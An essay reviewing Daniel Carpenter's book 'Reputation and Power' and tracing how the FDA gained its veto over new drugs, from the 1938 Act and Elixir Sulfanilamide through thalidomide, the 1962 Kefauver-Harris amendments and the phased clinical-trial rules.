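# Daniel Carpenter's Reputation and Power: how the FDA came to control new drugs

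## What the book argues: reputation, audiences and three kinds of power

A company may not sell a new prescription drug in the United States until it has sent its evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the agency has declared the drug safe and effective for its intended uses. Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (Princeton University Press, 2010) is an 800-page history of how the FDA gained that authority and used it. Carpenter is a political scientist at Harvard who studies government bureaucracies. According to Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), he spent twelve years on the research and used more than 100 archival collections on three continents, including the records of drug companies, research hospitals and foreign regulators.

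The book starts from the puzzle of why Americans, who are known for distrusting bureaucracy, let a fairly small agency veto the products of a very rich industry. In a draft introduction to *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter (2007) pointed out that such a veto is rare. Most regulators act once a product is on sale, by fining the maker, seizing stock or ordering a factory to pollute less. The FDA can keep an established company out of the market altogether, and it does so with fewer resources than most other agencies have. Its influence also extends well beyond the United States. When Carpenter wrote, the American drug market was by far the world's largest and had no national price controls, so a company anywhere that hoped for large profits had to satisfy the FDA first.

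Carpenter argues that the FDA's power rests largely on what people believe about it. Politicians, scientists, companies and the public came to see the agency as competent and vigilant, which made them willing to grant it authority and reluctant to fight it. He compares the FDA with itself at different dates, with its foreign counterparts, and with what it might have been. He does not say that it is too powerful or that it is stronger than the drug industry.

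The first half of the book is chronological, from the 1938 Act that created the veto to the fights over cancer and AIDS drugs that lasted into the early 1990s. The later chapters cover drug review, medical research, the monitoring of drugs already on sale, and the FDA's dealings with companies and foreign governments.

### Reputation and its audiences

A reputation, in Carpenter's sense, is the set of beliefs that an audience holds about an organisation's capacities, intentions, history and mission (Carpenter and Krause, 2012, *Reputation and Public Administration*). An audience is any group whose beliefs affect what the agency can do. Congress can expand or cut the FDA's powers, judges can uphold or strike down its orders, and companies can cooperate or sue. Since these groups want different things, one agency can have several reputations at once. Carpenter describes the FDA as both a protector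 whom the public trusts and a police officer whom drug firms fear.

Audiences judge the agency on four kinds of reputation, which Henry Miller, a physician and former FDA official, sets out in his review of the book, *Drug Kingpin* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010). Its performative reputation depends on whether it makes the right decisions, and its technical reputation on whether it has the expertise and methods to do so. Its procedural reputation depends on whether it follows the procedures that law and science prescribe, and its moral reputation on whether it shows compassion and resists improper influence. A single decision can improve one reputation and damage another. For example, an FDA reviewer who asks for another year of trials on a cancer drug may impress pharmacologists but appall patients who do not expect to live that long.

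Officials therefore have a reputation to protect, and they know how easily they can lose it. In the long review *Power to the People or to the Professionals*, Melnick (2011), a political scientist at Boston College, quotes Carpenter's remark that the caution of many agencies goes beyond ordinary risk aversion to "aversion to reputational damage", since a reputation takes far less time to damage than to build.

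### Directive, gatekeeping and conceptual power

Carpenter divides the FDA's power into three kinds. Directive power is the ability to order firms or researchers to do something or stop doing it. It includes rules for factories and labels, and restrictions on drugs already on the market. In September 2010, for instance, the FDA announced sharp limits on sales of the diabetes drug Avandia because of its heart risks, as the physician Marcia Angell noted in The New York Review of Books the following month.

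Gatekeeping power comes from being able to keep a product off the market or stop its testing. The famous example is thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of birth defects abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, declined to let it onto the American market.

Conceptual power, which is harder to see, is the ability to shape the vocabulary, methods and standards that other people use. Carpenter's examples include the three-phase sequence of clinical trials and the rules for deciding when a generic drug is equivalent to the original. The heart drug TPA shows how such standards can affect a product. Genentech, a Californian biotechnology company, had good evidence that TPA dissolved the blood clots behind heart attacks. On 29 May 1987 a panel of FDA advisers accepted that evidence but declined to recommend approval. The panel wanted proof that patients lived longer or kept better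 heart function, and Bennett reported in *Genentech's TPA Faced Tougher Test Before FDA* that the company's studies had not shown either.

A veto can affect a company's decisions even if it is never used. Suppose a company must decide whether to spend $100 million on the final trials of a drug (the figures here are invented). Before the cost of those trials, the drug will be worth $500 million if the FDA approves it and nothing if it doesn't. If *p* is the chance of approval, the expected gain in millions of dollars is 500*p* − 100, which is positive only if *p* is above 20%.

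Say the managers think there is a 50% chance that the trials will go well, and a 50% chance that the FDA will then accept the results. That makes *p* 25% and the expected gain $25 million, so they go ahead. Now they hear that FDA reviewers have become stricter, and they lower the second figure to 30%. The chance of approval drops to 15%, the expected gain becomes an expected loss of $25 million, and the project ends. The drug has not changed and the FDA has refused nothing. All that moved was the managers' belief about the agency, which is to say its reputation. (A drug worth $2 billion would survive the same change of mind, because its threshold is only 5%. Fear of the regulator bites hardest on drugs with modest prospects.)

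Carpenter said in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010) that companies do abandon promising compounds in this way in the middle phase of trials, and that the news rarely reports it. Melnick draws a similar point from the book's account of Merck, which kept the FDA's trust partly by dropping many doubtful products early. A cancelled project looks much the same from outside whether the managers feared the FDA or had lost faith in the drug, so a historian needs companies' internal records to tell which.

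Genentech's shareholders felt the veto more directly. Los Angeles Times' *Rejection of Genentech's Heart Drug Surprises Biotechnology Investors* (1987) describes a five-hour hearing that ended with the panel rejecting TPA outright, after which the shares fell $11.50 to $36.75, or about 24%. The political scientist Keith Whittington opens his review, Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, with the story, but he understates the rejection when he attributes the loss to the "mere suggestion" that the panel had doubts. The panel's role was only advisory, and the FDA itself never turned TPA down. Los Angeles Times' *Genentech Calls Approval by FDA of Heart Drug Biotech 'Endorsement'* reported its approval that November.

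Genentech's president, G. Kirk Raab, explained the relationship with a story from his time as a young drug salesman in Brazil. When he argued with a soldier who had barred him from an airstrip, the soldier pointed a rifle at him and released the safety catch. Raab said the FDA was "standing there with a machine gun against the pharmaceutical industry", and that a company had better be its friend. The share price alone is good evidence of gatekeeping power but rather weak evidence about reputation, because investors were pricing in a delay that analysts expected to cost $350 million in revenue over five years, and any agency with a legal veto could have caused such a delay. Raab's advice is closer to Carpenter's argument, since it concerns how a firm should behave before it asks the FDA for anything.

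### The rival theories: capture and overreach

The book's account of regulation competes with two older ones, regulatory capture and overreach. Capture theory holds that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued that firms secure laws that suit them from the start, while the political scientist Marver Bernstein thought that agencies begin independent and are captured as they age. The overreach account treats the FDA as an obstacle to industry, eager for more authority and hostile to innovation.

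Carpenter argues against capture by pointing out that the drug industry and the American Medical Association, the main doctors' organisation, strongly opposed many of the powers that the FDA gained. He argues against overreach by citing the agency's flexibility over HIV drugs, cancer drugs and even alternative medicine. Neither reply is complete. Industry opposition is strong evidence against Stigler's version of capture but much weaker evidence against Bernstein's, which allows for an agency that was independent at first. A believer in overreach could answer that the FDA was flexible only when desperate patients forced it to be.

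Carpenter also questions the evidence offered for capture. Scholars have often inferred that a regulator was on the side of large, established firms because those firms got quicker or more favourable decisions. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) built a mathematical model of an agency that must keep choosing between approving a product now and waiting to learn more, and asked whether big firms might come out ahead even if the agency had not been captured. He said in Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Carpenter on Smart Regulation* (2021) that they can, even if the regulator has no preference about what kind of firm it deals with, because a dislike of uncertainty is enough to produce this result. To prove capture, one would have to know what an uncaptured agency would have done in the same situation. That is a fair demand, but it makes capture hard to rule out as well as hard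 to prove.

Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that the picture of an industry intimidated by its regulator holds only from the 1930s to the early 1990s. Since 1992, drug firms have paid user fees that fund the FDA's reviews and come with review deadlines, and he accepts that this arrangement has made the agency look closer to industry.

### What the theory predicts

The economist Tyler Cowen, who considered the book the most detailed study of a regulatory agency ever written, noted in Marginal Revolution's *Reputation and Power, a new theory of the FDA* that Carpenter's theory allows for bias toward either laxity or strictness. Such a theory risks explaining whatever happens, so it is useful only if it can predict which bias will occur.

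Carpenter's rule, quoted in *Missing Areas in the Bureaucratic Reputation Framework* (Maor, 2016), is to "look at the audience, and look at the threats". This implies that the FDA will be slow to approve a drug when a bad approval would embarrass it and nobody influential is waiting for the drug. It will move faster when organised patients and the press are watching a disease. After approval it will become lenient, because withdrawing a drug means admitting a mistake. Melnick finds that pattern in the book's account of how the FDA treated drugs already on sale.

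Carpenter tested the expectation about speed statistically in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), comparing review times while controlling for many clinical factors. Reviews were shorter for diseases with more media coverage and for those whose richest patient organisation had more money. Which party controlled Congress or the White House made no apparent difference. This is decent support, because one can measure a group's wealth and a disease's press coverage without knowing how the FDA ruled, so the explanation is not simply fitted to the outcome. A general tendency to overreach would not produce such differences between diseases. Capture is harder to rule out, because drug companies have helped to fund patient groups, as a former FDA employee notes in a review of the book for Asterisk.

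The theory is less convincing when applied to single decisions, because a historian can usually find, in hindsight, some audience that the FDA might have wanted to please. Maor adds that researchers have paid little attention to how audiences form their beliefs. Melnick calls the theory "somewhat underdeveloped" and doubts that it can explain the agency's decline since the 1990s.

Other reviewers had doubts about the method. Carpenter combines archival history, statistics and formal models, among other methods, and admits to having "mastered none of the trades". Miller agreed, and thought the mixture had added more weight than insight. The law professor David Zaring called the book "methodologically eclectic". Kathleen Boozang repeated that description in Jotwell in 2012 but still judged the work invaluable. Mixing methods has a practical justification, since review times can reveal a pattern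 across many drugs, but letters and memos are needed to learn what officials were thinking.

### A history without a verdict

Carpenter does not say whether the FDA is too strict or too lenient. Melnick remarked on this with some admiration. The economist Robin Hanson, who had skimmed the book and heard Carpenter speak, complained in Overcoming Bias' *Regulator Status* that it goes out of its way to avoid the question. Hanson also thought that the reputation Carpenter admires was for scientific prestige, which an agency can have without being any good at weighing harm, health and cost. This is a serious point, because in Carpenter's scheme an agency draws power from what its audiences believe, and they may believe it for poor reasons.

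Angell, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, criticized the same weakness from the opposite political direction. She considers the FDA too close to the companies it regulates. Her main criticism was that the book hardly addresses whether the agency does its essential job of ensuring that drugs are safe and effective. It describes a loss of public trust, she wrote, without examining whether the FDA deserved to lose it, and it gives three sentences to the loosening of rules on advertising to consumers.

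Carpenter replied in The New York Review of Books that he had not ignored industry influence, since the book argues that user fees made industry an audience "as if inside the agency's head". This answers the charge of neglect better than Angell's question about whether the distrust was justified. In his Pharmaceutical Executive interview that November, he said he was not against making judgements and shared Angell's wish for a fuller database of clinical trials and faster approval of generics. But he saw value in trying to understand the FDA "for what it is, rather than what it should be".

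## The 1938 Act: how the FDA gained a veto over new drugs

Before 1938, an American company could sell a new drug without asking permission from any federal agency or even notifying one. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned interstate trade in "adulterated" or "misbranded" drugs (roughly, those that were impure or falsely labelled). Officials could seize the goods or take the maker to court, but only after the drug had gone on sale. David Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the 1938 Act, explained in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that officials could do nothing about a lethal drug if it matched its stated strength and carried an honest label.

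False promises of a cure were hard to punish too, because the government had to show that a claim was fraudulent as well as false. The maker of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold to diabetics, stood trial and won. Cavers pointed out that a diabetic who took Banbar instead of insulin would die as surely as if the weed were poisonous.

### The campaign for a stronger law

The FDA then belonged to the Department of Agriculture. In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the new assistant secretary there, asked the FDA's chief, Walter Campbell, whether the 1906 Act was good enough. Campbell thought it was not, and President Franklin Roosevelt agreed to a revision. A group made up mostly of FDA officials and department lawyers wrote a bill. Royal Copeland, a senator from New York and a physician, introduced it on 12 June 1933, though he later admitted that he had not read all of it.

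The bill would have banned drugs that were dangerous when used as the label directed, and it would have put drug advertising under the FDA. It did not include a veto over new drugs. The group's task was to improve the policing of products already on sale. Cavers believed a licensing system would protect consumers much better, but he thought Congress would never have accepted one and the science might not have been ready for it.

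Even the milder bill met fierce opposition. Drug makers said it would take away Americans' right to treat themselves and turn the Secretary of Agriculture into a "czar". Most newspapers ignored the bill, and Cavers suspected they feared losing advertising revenue. The New York Times seems to have put it on the front page only once in five years, when the paper reported a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

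The FDA could not legally spend public money on lobbying Congress, so it put together an exhibition of products that the 1906 Act allowed. The FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of its official history, lists some of the exhibits, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman, a radium tonic that killed its users slowly, and Banbar. A journalist named the display the "Chamber of Horrors". The bill's most active public supporters were national women's organisations, which kept working for it after Consumers' Research, a more militant group, attacked it as too weak. The American Medical Association (AMA) was lukewarm about the bill. Its witness at a 1934 hearing denied that the AMA was behind it, and Cavers remarked that the tepid testimony proved this.

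The Senate passed versions in 1935 and 1937. In 1936 the House killed the bill by voting 190 to 70 against giving the FDA even a limited say over advertising. By the autumn of 1937 the latest version was still in a House committee.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was a valuable new treatment for streptococcal infections, which doctors gave as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. Carol Ballentine describes what followed in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), an article for the FDA's magazine. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet chemical used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the raspberry-flavoured mixture for taste, appearance and smell. Nobody tested whether it was poisonous,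 although medical journals had already linked the solvent to kidney damage. From early September the company sent out 633 shipments.

On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the AMA that patients were dying. The AMA's laboratory identified the solvent as the poison, and the association issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The FDA learned of the deaths three days later from a New York physician, and its inspector soon confirmed that eight children and one adult had died. Massengill had already sent telegrams asking for the product back, but without warning that it could kill. The FDA made the company send a second, blunter set.

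The agency then put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search. At one business they went through 20,000 sales slips. In Texas, a salesman revealed where his stock had gone only after state authorities jailed him. An inspector in South Carolina found a bottle on the grave of a lumber-mill worker, whose family had followed the local custom of leaving a dead person's medicines there. The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The rest killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

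The FDA could not seize the drug for being poisonous, only for being falsely labeled. "Elixir" properly means a solution in alcohol, and the product contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to act. Campbell called the charge "technical and trivial" and asked for a law requiring every medicine to be safe when used as directed. Massengill's owner said he felt no responsibility for the deaths. Watkins killed himself. Time reported in 1938 that families had collected more than $150,000 in damages, while the government could bring only minor charges under the 1906 Act.

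### Tragedy or agency?

According to the FDA's official history, public outcry then propelled the bill through Congress. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Carpenter and Gisela Sin discuss this "tragedy narrative", in which a disaster angers the public and politicians respond with a new law. In a passage from *Reputation and Power* quoted by Asterisk, Carpenter disputes the idea that catastrophe is "the mother of U.S. pharmaceutical policy". He argues that the FDA and its allies in Congress shaped how people understood the deaths.

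According to Whittington's Reason Foundation review, early statements from the AMA and Massengill stressed that one group of victims had been seeing a "Negro" doctor, and newspapers played the story down as one about Black southerners taking a dangerous cure for venereal disease. Then Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, distributed photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died after taking the elixir for strep throat. She was almost certainly Joan, a Tulsa child whose mother wrote to Roosevelt about hearing "that little voice screaming with pain". FDA officials used the attention to argue that the government should license every new drug before sale.

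Reviewers disagree about whether the victims were mostly Black men treated for venereal disease, as first portrayed. Melnick writes that these men were "by far the most numerous victims", and the Asterisk reviewer also calls the victims predominantly African-American men. Whittington thinks this picture was "not particularly accurate", since the company sold the drug nationally, for many ailments and especially for children.

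The surviving counts partly support both sides. About a third of the dead were children, but Time's *Fatal Remedy*, published when 41 deaths were known, reported that most of the victims had gonorrhea. The victims' ages also varied by place. US Deadly Events' *Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoning due to addition of diethylene glycol* lists eleven deaths in Tulsa, eight of them children aged eight or under, and 23 confirmed victims in Mississippi, at least 14 of them grown men. Men were probably the largest group overall. Neither these counts nor Ballentine's account for the FDA records race, so the stronger claim about Black men remains unproven.

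The photographs' influence is also easy to overstate. The Asterisk review says that public sympathy moved Congress only after an official report highlighted the girl's death. But Cavers records that both houses had passed resolutions asking for that report, so the deaths had caught their attention before they read it.

Cavers thought that some new law was nearly always likely, even without the deaths, but he held them "directly responsible" for the section on new drugs. In a short session late in 1937, Copeland introduced a separate bill to keep any new drug off the market until the Secretary had found it "not unsafe". The Senate passed it without debate in May 1938, and a fuller House version went into the main bill. The full title of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) still mentions only "adulterated and misbranded" goods, as the old law had.

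This is awkward for part of Carpenter's case. The Asterisk reviewer says that the FDA had wanted the authority to approve drugs for some time before 1937, and Melnick says that officials used the tragedy to advance policies they had long favoured. That is true of most of the Act. It is doubtful for the veto, because a group composed mainly of FDA officials had left it out in 1933. (Cavers called himself a biased judge, and his own drafting work had largely ended by 1934, so he may not have known what officials wanted later.)

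The deaths alone do not explain the veto either. Campbell reminded the public that dinitrophenol, another recent drug, had killed and blinded people and was still doing so, yet those injuries had not led Congress to give the FDA a veto. The elixir was harder to ignore because it killed quickly and was easy to trace to one company. But a bill was also already before Congress when the deaths occurred, and the FDA then showed that it could track down nearly every bottle. Without the campaign, Congress might still have passed something like Copeland's short bill, but that law would have been much narrower, and senators might have been less willing to trust the FDA with it.

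Even after the deaths, the main bill nearly failed because apple growers resented federal limits on insecticide residues. They persuaded a House committee to make it easier for district courts to block regulations, and Wallace said he would rather keep the 1906 Act than accept the clause. Negotiators softened it, and Roosevelt signed the bill on 25 June 1938. In WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA*, Carpenter makes a milder argument than in his book, saying that reform needs both a sense of crisis and an agency that people trust. This fits the evidence better than either explanation alone.

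### How a new drug application worked

A company first had to work out whether its product was "new". Under the Act, a drug was new if qualified experts did not generally recognise it as safe for the uses on its label. A familiar drug could become new again if the maker changed its dose, its use or, as with the elixir, its solvent. Even with good test results, a drug remained new until it had also been used for a material time or to a material extent. Drugs already on sale under essentially the same labelling when the Act took effect were exempt.

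The company then filed a new drug application, which had to contain full reports of its safety tests, a list of ingredients, the exact composition, a description of how the company made the drug and controlled its quality, and the proposed labelling. Officials could also ask for samples. The law let qualified experts use the drug experimentally in the meantime.

Filing started a clock. If the government did nothing for 60 days, the application took effect and the company could start selling. Officials who needed longer could extend the period to 180 days by giving notice. To refuse an application they had to hold a hearing and make one of four findings:

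- the safety tests were inadequate;
- the tests showed that the drug was unsafe, or failed to show that it was safe;
- the manufacturing methods could not maintain the drug's quality;
- there was too little information to judge its safety.

The company could appeal to a district court, but the judge had to accept the government's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. Officials could also suspend an application later if new evidence showed that the drug was unsafe.

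The 60-day rule favoured companies, since a drug went through by default if the reviewer was slow or distracted. Frances Kelsey had to deal with this rule when she reviewed thalidomide. But the grounds for refusal favoured the FDA, because a reviewer could reject a drug simply because the company had not provided enough evidence. Under the 1906 Act, the government had to prove its case against a drug.

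Ralph Smith, the head of the FDA's New Drug Branch, gave figures for the Act's first 18 years in *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs*. By the end of January 1956, companies had filed 10,350 applications, including some for veterinary drugs, and 7,365 had taken effect. Of the rest, about 1,800 were incomplete, 600 were for products that turned out not to be new, and 100 were still pending. Companies had withdrawn some 500 others, usually after the FDA objected to the evidence of safety. These groups account for practically all of the remaining applications, so there can have been few formal refusals. This is good evidence for Carpenter's view of gatekeeping power, since companies were giving way before the agency had to use its veto.

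The courts also helped the FDA. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's president for shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs, without requiring proof that he knew about the offence. In her Jotwell review, Boozang cites the case as the leading example of how the FDA's reputation led other branches of government to strengthen it. The case is rather weak evidence for that, since judges may enforce a strict law because Congress wrote it that way, whatever they think of the agency. It also had no direct bearing on the veto, because it concerned drugs that had already been shipped.

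### Judging efficacy under a safety law

The 1938 definition of a new drug mentioned only safety. Congress added the words "and effectiveness" in *Public Law 87-781* (1962). By then FDA reviewers had been considering efficacy for years.

Smith set out their reasoning in 1956. No drug is completely safe, so a reviewer has to ask whether a drug's dangers are worth accepting. He wrote that the FDA would allow a drug it knew to be dangerous only if the drug could save or prolong life and there was "no safer efficacious remedy". Suppose, with invented figures, that a disease kills 50 of every 1,000 patients. A new drug prevents half of those deaths but kills one patient in 1,000 itself. Most doctors would accept one death to save 25 lives. If the drug does not work, it kills one patient and saves none. And if an older drug saves the same 25 people without killing anyone, the new one is hard to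 justify. The new drug is equally dangerous in all three cases, so a reviewer cannot tell whether to accept it without knowing how well it works. Smith therefore listed "therapeutic results" among the data that an application should contain.

Opponents replied that efficacy was a medical question for each doctor to decide with each patient, and that Congress had given the FDA no authority over it. The wording of the Act supported them. But the FDA's logic was sound for dangerous drugs, and it is hard to see how else a reviewer could have applied the word "safe" to a cancer drug.

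Companies had other complaints by the 1950s. Whittington mentions that they were angry when inspectors claimed the right to examine factories' personnel policies, and when the FDA demanded new clinical trials for weaker doses of drugs it had already allowed. The agency also insisted on checking package inserts and marketing brochures before doctors saw them.

The AMA had more to lose than most, because it had long judged drugs itself. Since 1905 its Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry had awarded a seal of approval to drugs it considered safe and effective, and the association's journal refused advertisements for those it judged unsafe. Government reviewers took over much of this role, and the AMA eventually dropped the seal. Boozang adds that the AMA saw the FDA's growing powers as a threat to doctors' freedom to decide for themselves. The elixir had weakened that argument, since some of its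 victims had taken it on a doctor's prescription. A. S. Calhoun, a Mississippi physician, had prescribed it to six patients who died, including one of his best friends.

Melnick, following Carpenter, says the 1962 law "merely legitimated" a power the FDA already had, but "merely" slightly overstates the case. Smith's argument works when a drug has serious risks to weigh against its benefits, but it gives a reviewer much less reason to reject a harmless pill that does nothing. Officials could argue, as Cavers had about Banbar, that a useless remedy is dangerous if it keeps a patient from a good one. That argument was weak for a mild tonic or a cold cure, and in 1961 the law still gave the FDA no explicit authority to refuse a safe drug because it didn't work.

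## Thalidomide, the 1962 amendments and phased trials

The German company Grünenthal developed the sedative thalidomide in 1953 and began selling it in West Germany in 1957. People could buy it there without a prescription, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Its American distributor, the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati, applied to the FDA on 12 September 1960, according to the historian Cheryl Warsh (2018).

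Frances Kelsey had joined the agency six weeks earlier, with a medical degree and a doctorate in pharmacology. In an oral history for the FDA, she recalled that her supervisors gave her the thalidomide file because she was new and they thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review.

### The thalidomide application

The 1938 Act's 60-day period had now begun. Kelsey could accept the application, formally refuse it, or call it incomplete and list what was missing. If she called it incomplete, a new 60-day period would begin when the company sent more evidence. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* says that a friend, Barbara Moulton, pointed out this third option to her. Kelsey sent her first such letter on 10 November 1960, just as the first 60 days ended.

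Kelsey reviewed the drug with a chemist, Lee Geismar, and a pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that they found the application "incomplete in many respects". Geismar, who read German, caught mistakes in Merrell's translations. Oyama suspected that the drug looked harmless in animals partly because they absorbed so little of it. The human evidence was about 30 doctors' reports, and Kelsey thought most were closer to testimonials than to studies.

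Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the 31 December issue of the *British Medical Journal*, which had reached her office late. In it, a doctor named Leslie Florence reported that patients who had taken thalidomide for some time had developed painful tingling in their arms and feet. Kelsey asked Merrell for more proof of safety. Joseph Murray, who handled the application for the company, travelled to Europe and reported that the effect was not very serious and might come from a poor diet. On 25 May Kelsey wrote to him that Merrell had apparently known about the nerve damage and had not disclosed it forthrightly.

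The nerve damage also made her ask about pregnancy. If a few months of the drug could injure an adult, nine months of exposure might injure a fetus. Merrell had tested it only in late pregnancy and did not want to do another study, though it agreed to put a warning on the label. KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019), an extract from a biography of Kelsey, quotes the memo of 26 September in which she recorded her concern about the fetus. Murray was then pressing for a decision so that the drug could be on sale by Christmas, when sedatives sold best.

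On 30 November 1961 Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. Merrell formally withdrew its application on 8 March 1962. Doctors attributed birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide to the drug. The best-known defects were missing or shortened limbs.

Kelsey admitted that the news surprised her. She had objected that nobody had shown the drug to be safe in pregnancy, but she had not expected missing limbs. Approval was also closer than the legend suggests. By the autumn of 1961 Merrell had agreed to warnings about both nerve damage and pregnancy, so a slightly better application might have put thalidomide in American pharmacies weeks before the German withdrawal.

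### The Americans who took it anyway

Although the FDA had kept thalidomide off the market, patients had still received it from doctors who were testing it. Merrell had given the agency the names of 30 or 40 of these doctors. In April 1962 Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University, returned from Germany and showed Kelsey photographs and case histories of children affected by the drug. The FDA then demanded a full list from Merrell and received more than 1,000 names. The company had told many of these doctors that approval was near and that they need not bother much with records. Many patients did not know that the drug was experimental.

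About 20,000 Americans took thalidomide in these trials, according to Asterisk. The FDA found about 17 affected births in the United States and traced roughly ten to trial supplies and the rest to pills obtained abroad. Kelsey thought the count was incomplete because nobody knew how many miscarriages and stillbirths the drug had caused.

The loose trials may have delayed the discovery in Germany as well. A German researcher, H. Weicker, had asked American hospitals whether they were seeing more of these deformities. Only Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, reported cases. Weicker discounted thalidomide as the cause because he wrongly believed it was on sale all over the United States, in which case the deformities should have been widespread.

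### The leak of July 1962

Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, had been holding hearings on the drug industry since the late 1950s, beginning with high prices. Suzanne White Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* recounts that companies defended their profits by pointing to the cost of research, which led witnesses to describe how poor much of that research was. A former medical director of the drug company Squibb agreed that most research fails, but complained that "they market so many of their failures". The FDA had helped to draft a reform bill, but by the summer of 1962 it was failing in Congress.

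In July *The Washington Post* published Morton Mintz's article about Kelsey, the FDA "heroine" who had kept a bad drug off the market. Staff on Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee had given Mintz the story, and he had confirmed the details with the FDA. Carpenter calls it "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation". Kelsey recalled that Kefauver's group also nominated her for a presidential medal, after the White House had announced that year's winners. President Kennedy presented the medal in August, and the bill became law on 10 October.

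The sequence of events and the contents of the law both support Carpenter. Taussig had described the birth defects to a meeting of physicians in April and then to the House committee that was considering new drug laws, but the bill had not moved. The same facts had much more effect once a newspaper linked them to a likeable official. The law's requirement for proof of efficacy came out of Kefauver's hearings. The thalidomide disaster cannot explain it, because the drug worked well as a sedative and the harm came from its side effects.

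But the leak was only part of the cause. Kelsey thought the news of how widely Merrell had distributed the drug made the law possible. She had a point, because her refusal to approve the drug showed that the old Act was working, and only the uncontrolled trials showed that it needed repair.

Carpenter also argues that Kelsey's caution was no accident. In Melnick's summary of his view, her superiors appointed and supported her because she was the sort of tough, well-trained clinical pharmacologist the agency wanted. Kelsey's own recollections partly support this. She recalled that Ralph Smith, himself a pharmacologist, recruited her at a pharmacology meeting, and that several colleagues were already worried about what drugs might do to fetuses and infants. But she also said that Smith was looking for medical officers rather than pharmacologists, and that the review staff had only about a dozen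 physicians, some of them part-time. The agency struggled to attract doctors, so although it was glad to have a reviewer like Kelsey, it could not be very selective.

Frances Kelsey's fame helped the agency for decades. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that her refusal to approve thalidomide was "the most vivid event" in building the FDA's public reputation, and her photograph is on the cover of his book.

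### What Congress changed

The Drug Amendments of 1962, usually called the Kefauver-Harris amendments, ended the automatic approval of new drugs when the government did not object in time. The government now had 180 days either to approve an application or to offer the company a hearing, and no new drug could go on sale until it was approved.

Companies also had to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug worked as claimed. FDA reviewers now had clear authority to refuse a harmless pill that did not work. Junod notes that "substantial evidence" is a fairly undemanding legal phrase, and that a new drug did not have to be better than existing ones. The strict part, a late compromise over method, was that the evidence had to come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts.

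A controlled study compares patients who receive the drug with similar patients who do not. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people sleep better after taking a new pill, and 55 out of another 100 sleep better after taking a dummy pill. The drug then seems to have helped about five people in every 100, and even that gap could be chance. Researchers assign patients to the two groups at random so that doctors cannot give the new drug to the healthier ones. In a double-blind study, neither the patients nor the researchers know who is taking the drug.

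The third change brought human testing under federal rules. Congress said the government "may" require companies to report animal tests before trying a drug on people, to keep records, and to have investigators sign agreements to supervise their patients. The main compulsory requirement was patient consent. Senator Jacob Javits of New York had pressed for it after learning that people had taken thalidomide without knowing it was experimental. The clause was weaker than Kelsey remembered, because doctors could skip consent if they thought it was not feasible or not in the patient's interest.

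### Phased trials

FDA officials put the phases of drug testing into the regulations of 1963; they are not in the drug-testing sections of the 1962 law. A company now had to file a notice with the FDA before testing a new drug in people. It described the drug's chemistry, its results in animals, the planned trials and the doctors who would run them. Officials called the notice an IND, from "investigational exemption for a new drug", because it exempted the company from the ban on shipping unapproved drugs. If the FDA was satisfied, the drug went through three phases.

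| Phase | Who takes the drug | Main purpose | Usual size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually healthy volunteers | To learn how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises | 20 to 80 people |
| 2 | Patients with the disease, closely watched | To get early evidence of whether the drug works and what its common short-term risks are | Up to several hundred |
| 3 | A larger and more varied group of patients | To weigh benefits against risks and gather information for the label | Several hundred to several thousand |

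These sizes come from the FDA's 1987 revision of its trial rules, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. Kelsey described the earlier system by the number of doctors involved, with five or ten centres in phase 2 and perhaps a hundred investigators in phase 3. Neither version allowed a company to hand a barely tested sedative to 1,000 doctors. The 1987 revision also covered the "clinical hold", an FDA order that delays or stops a trial. Such an order lets the FDA use its gatekeeping power years before a company asks to sell the drug.

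The history of these rules mostly supports Carpenter's claim that the three phases show conceptual power. Congress left "adequate" and "well-controlled" undefined and gave officials wide discretion over testing. According to Junod, the FDA had begun writing rules on human trials under the 1938 Act, before the new law passed. It did not formally define a well-controlled study until 1970. Melnick says officials equated the phrase with randomised, double-blind trials using placebos. That was the ideal, but the 1970 rules also allowed comparison with another active drug or even with past patients, and ruled out only studies with no control at all.

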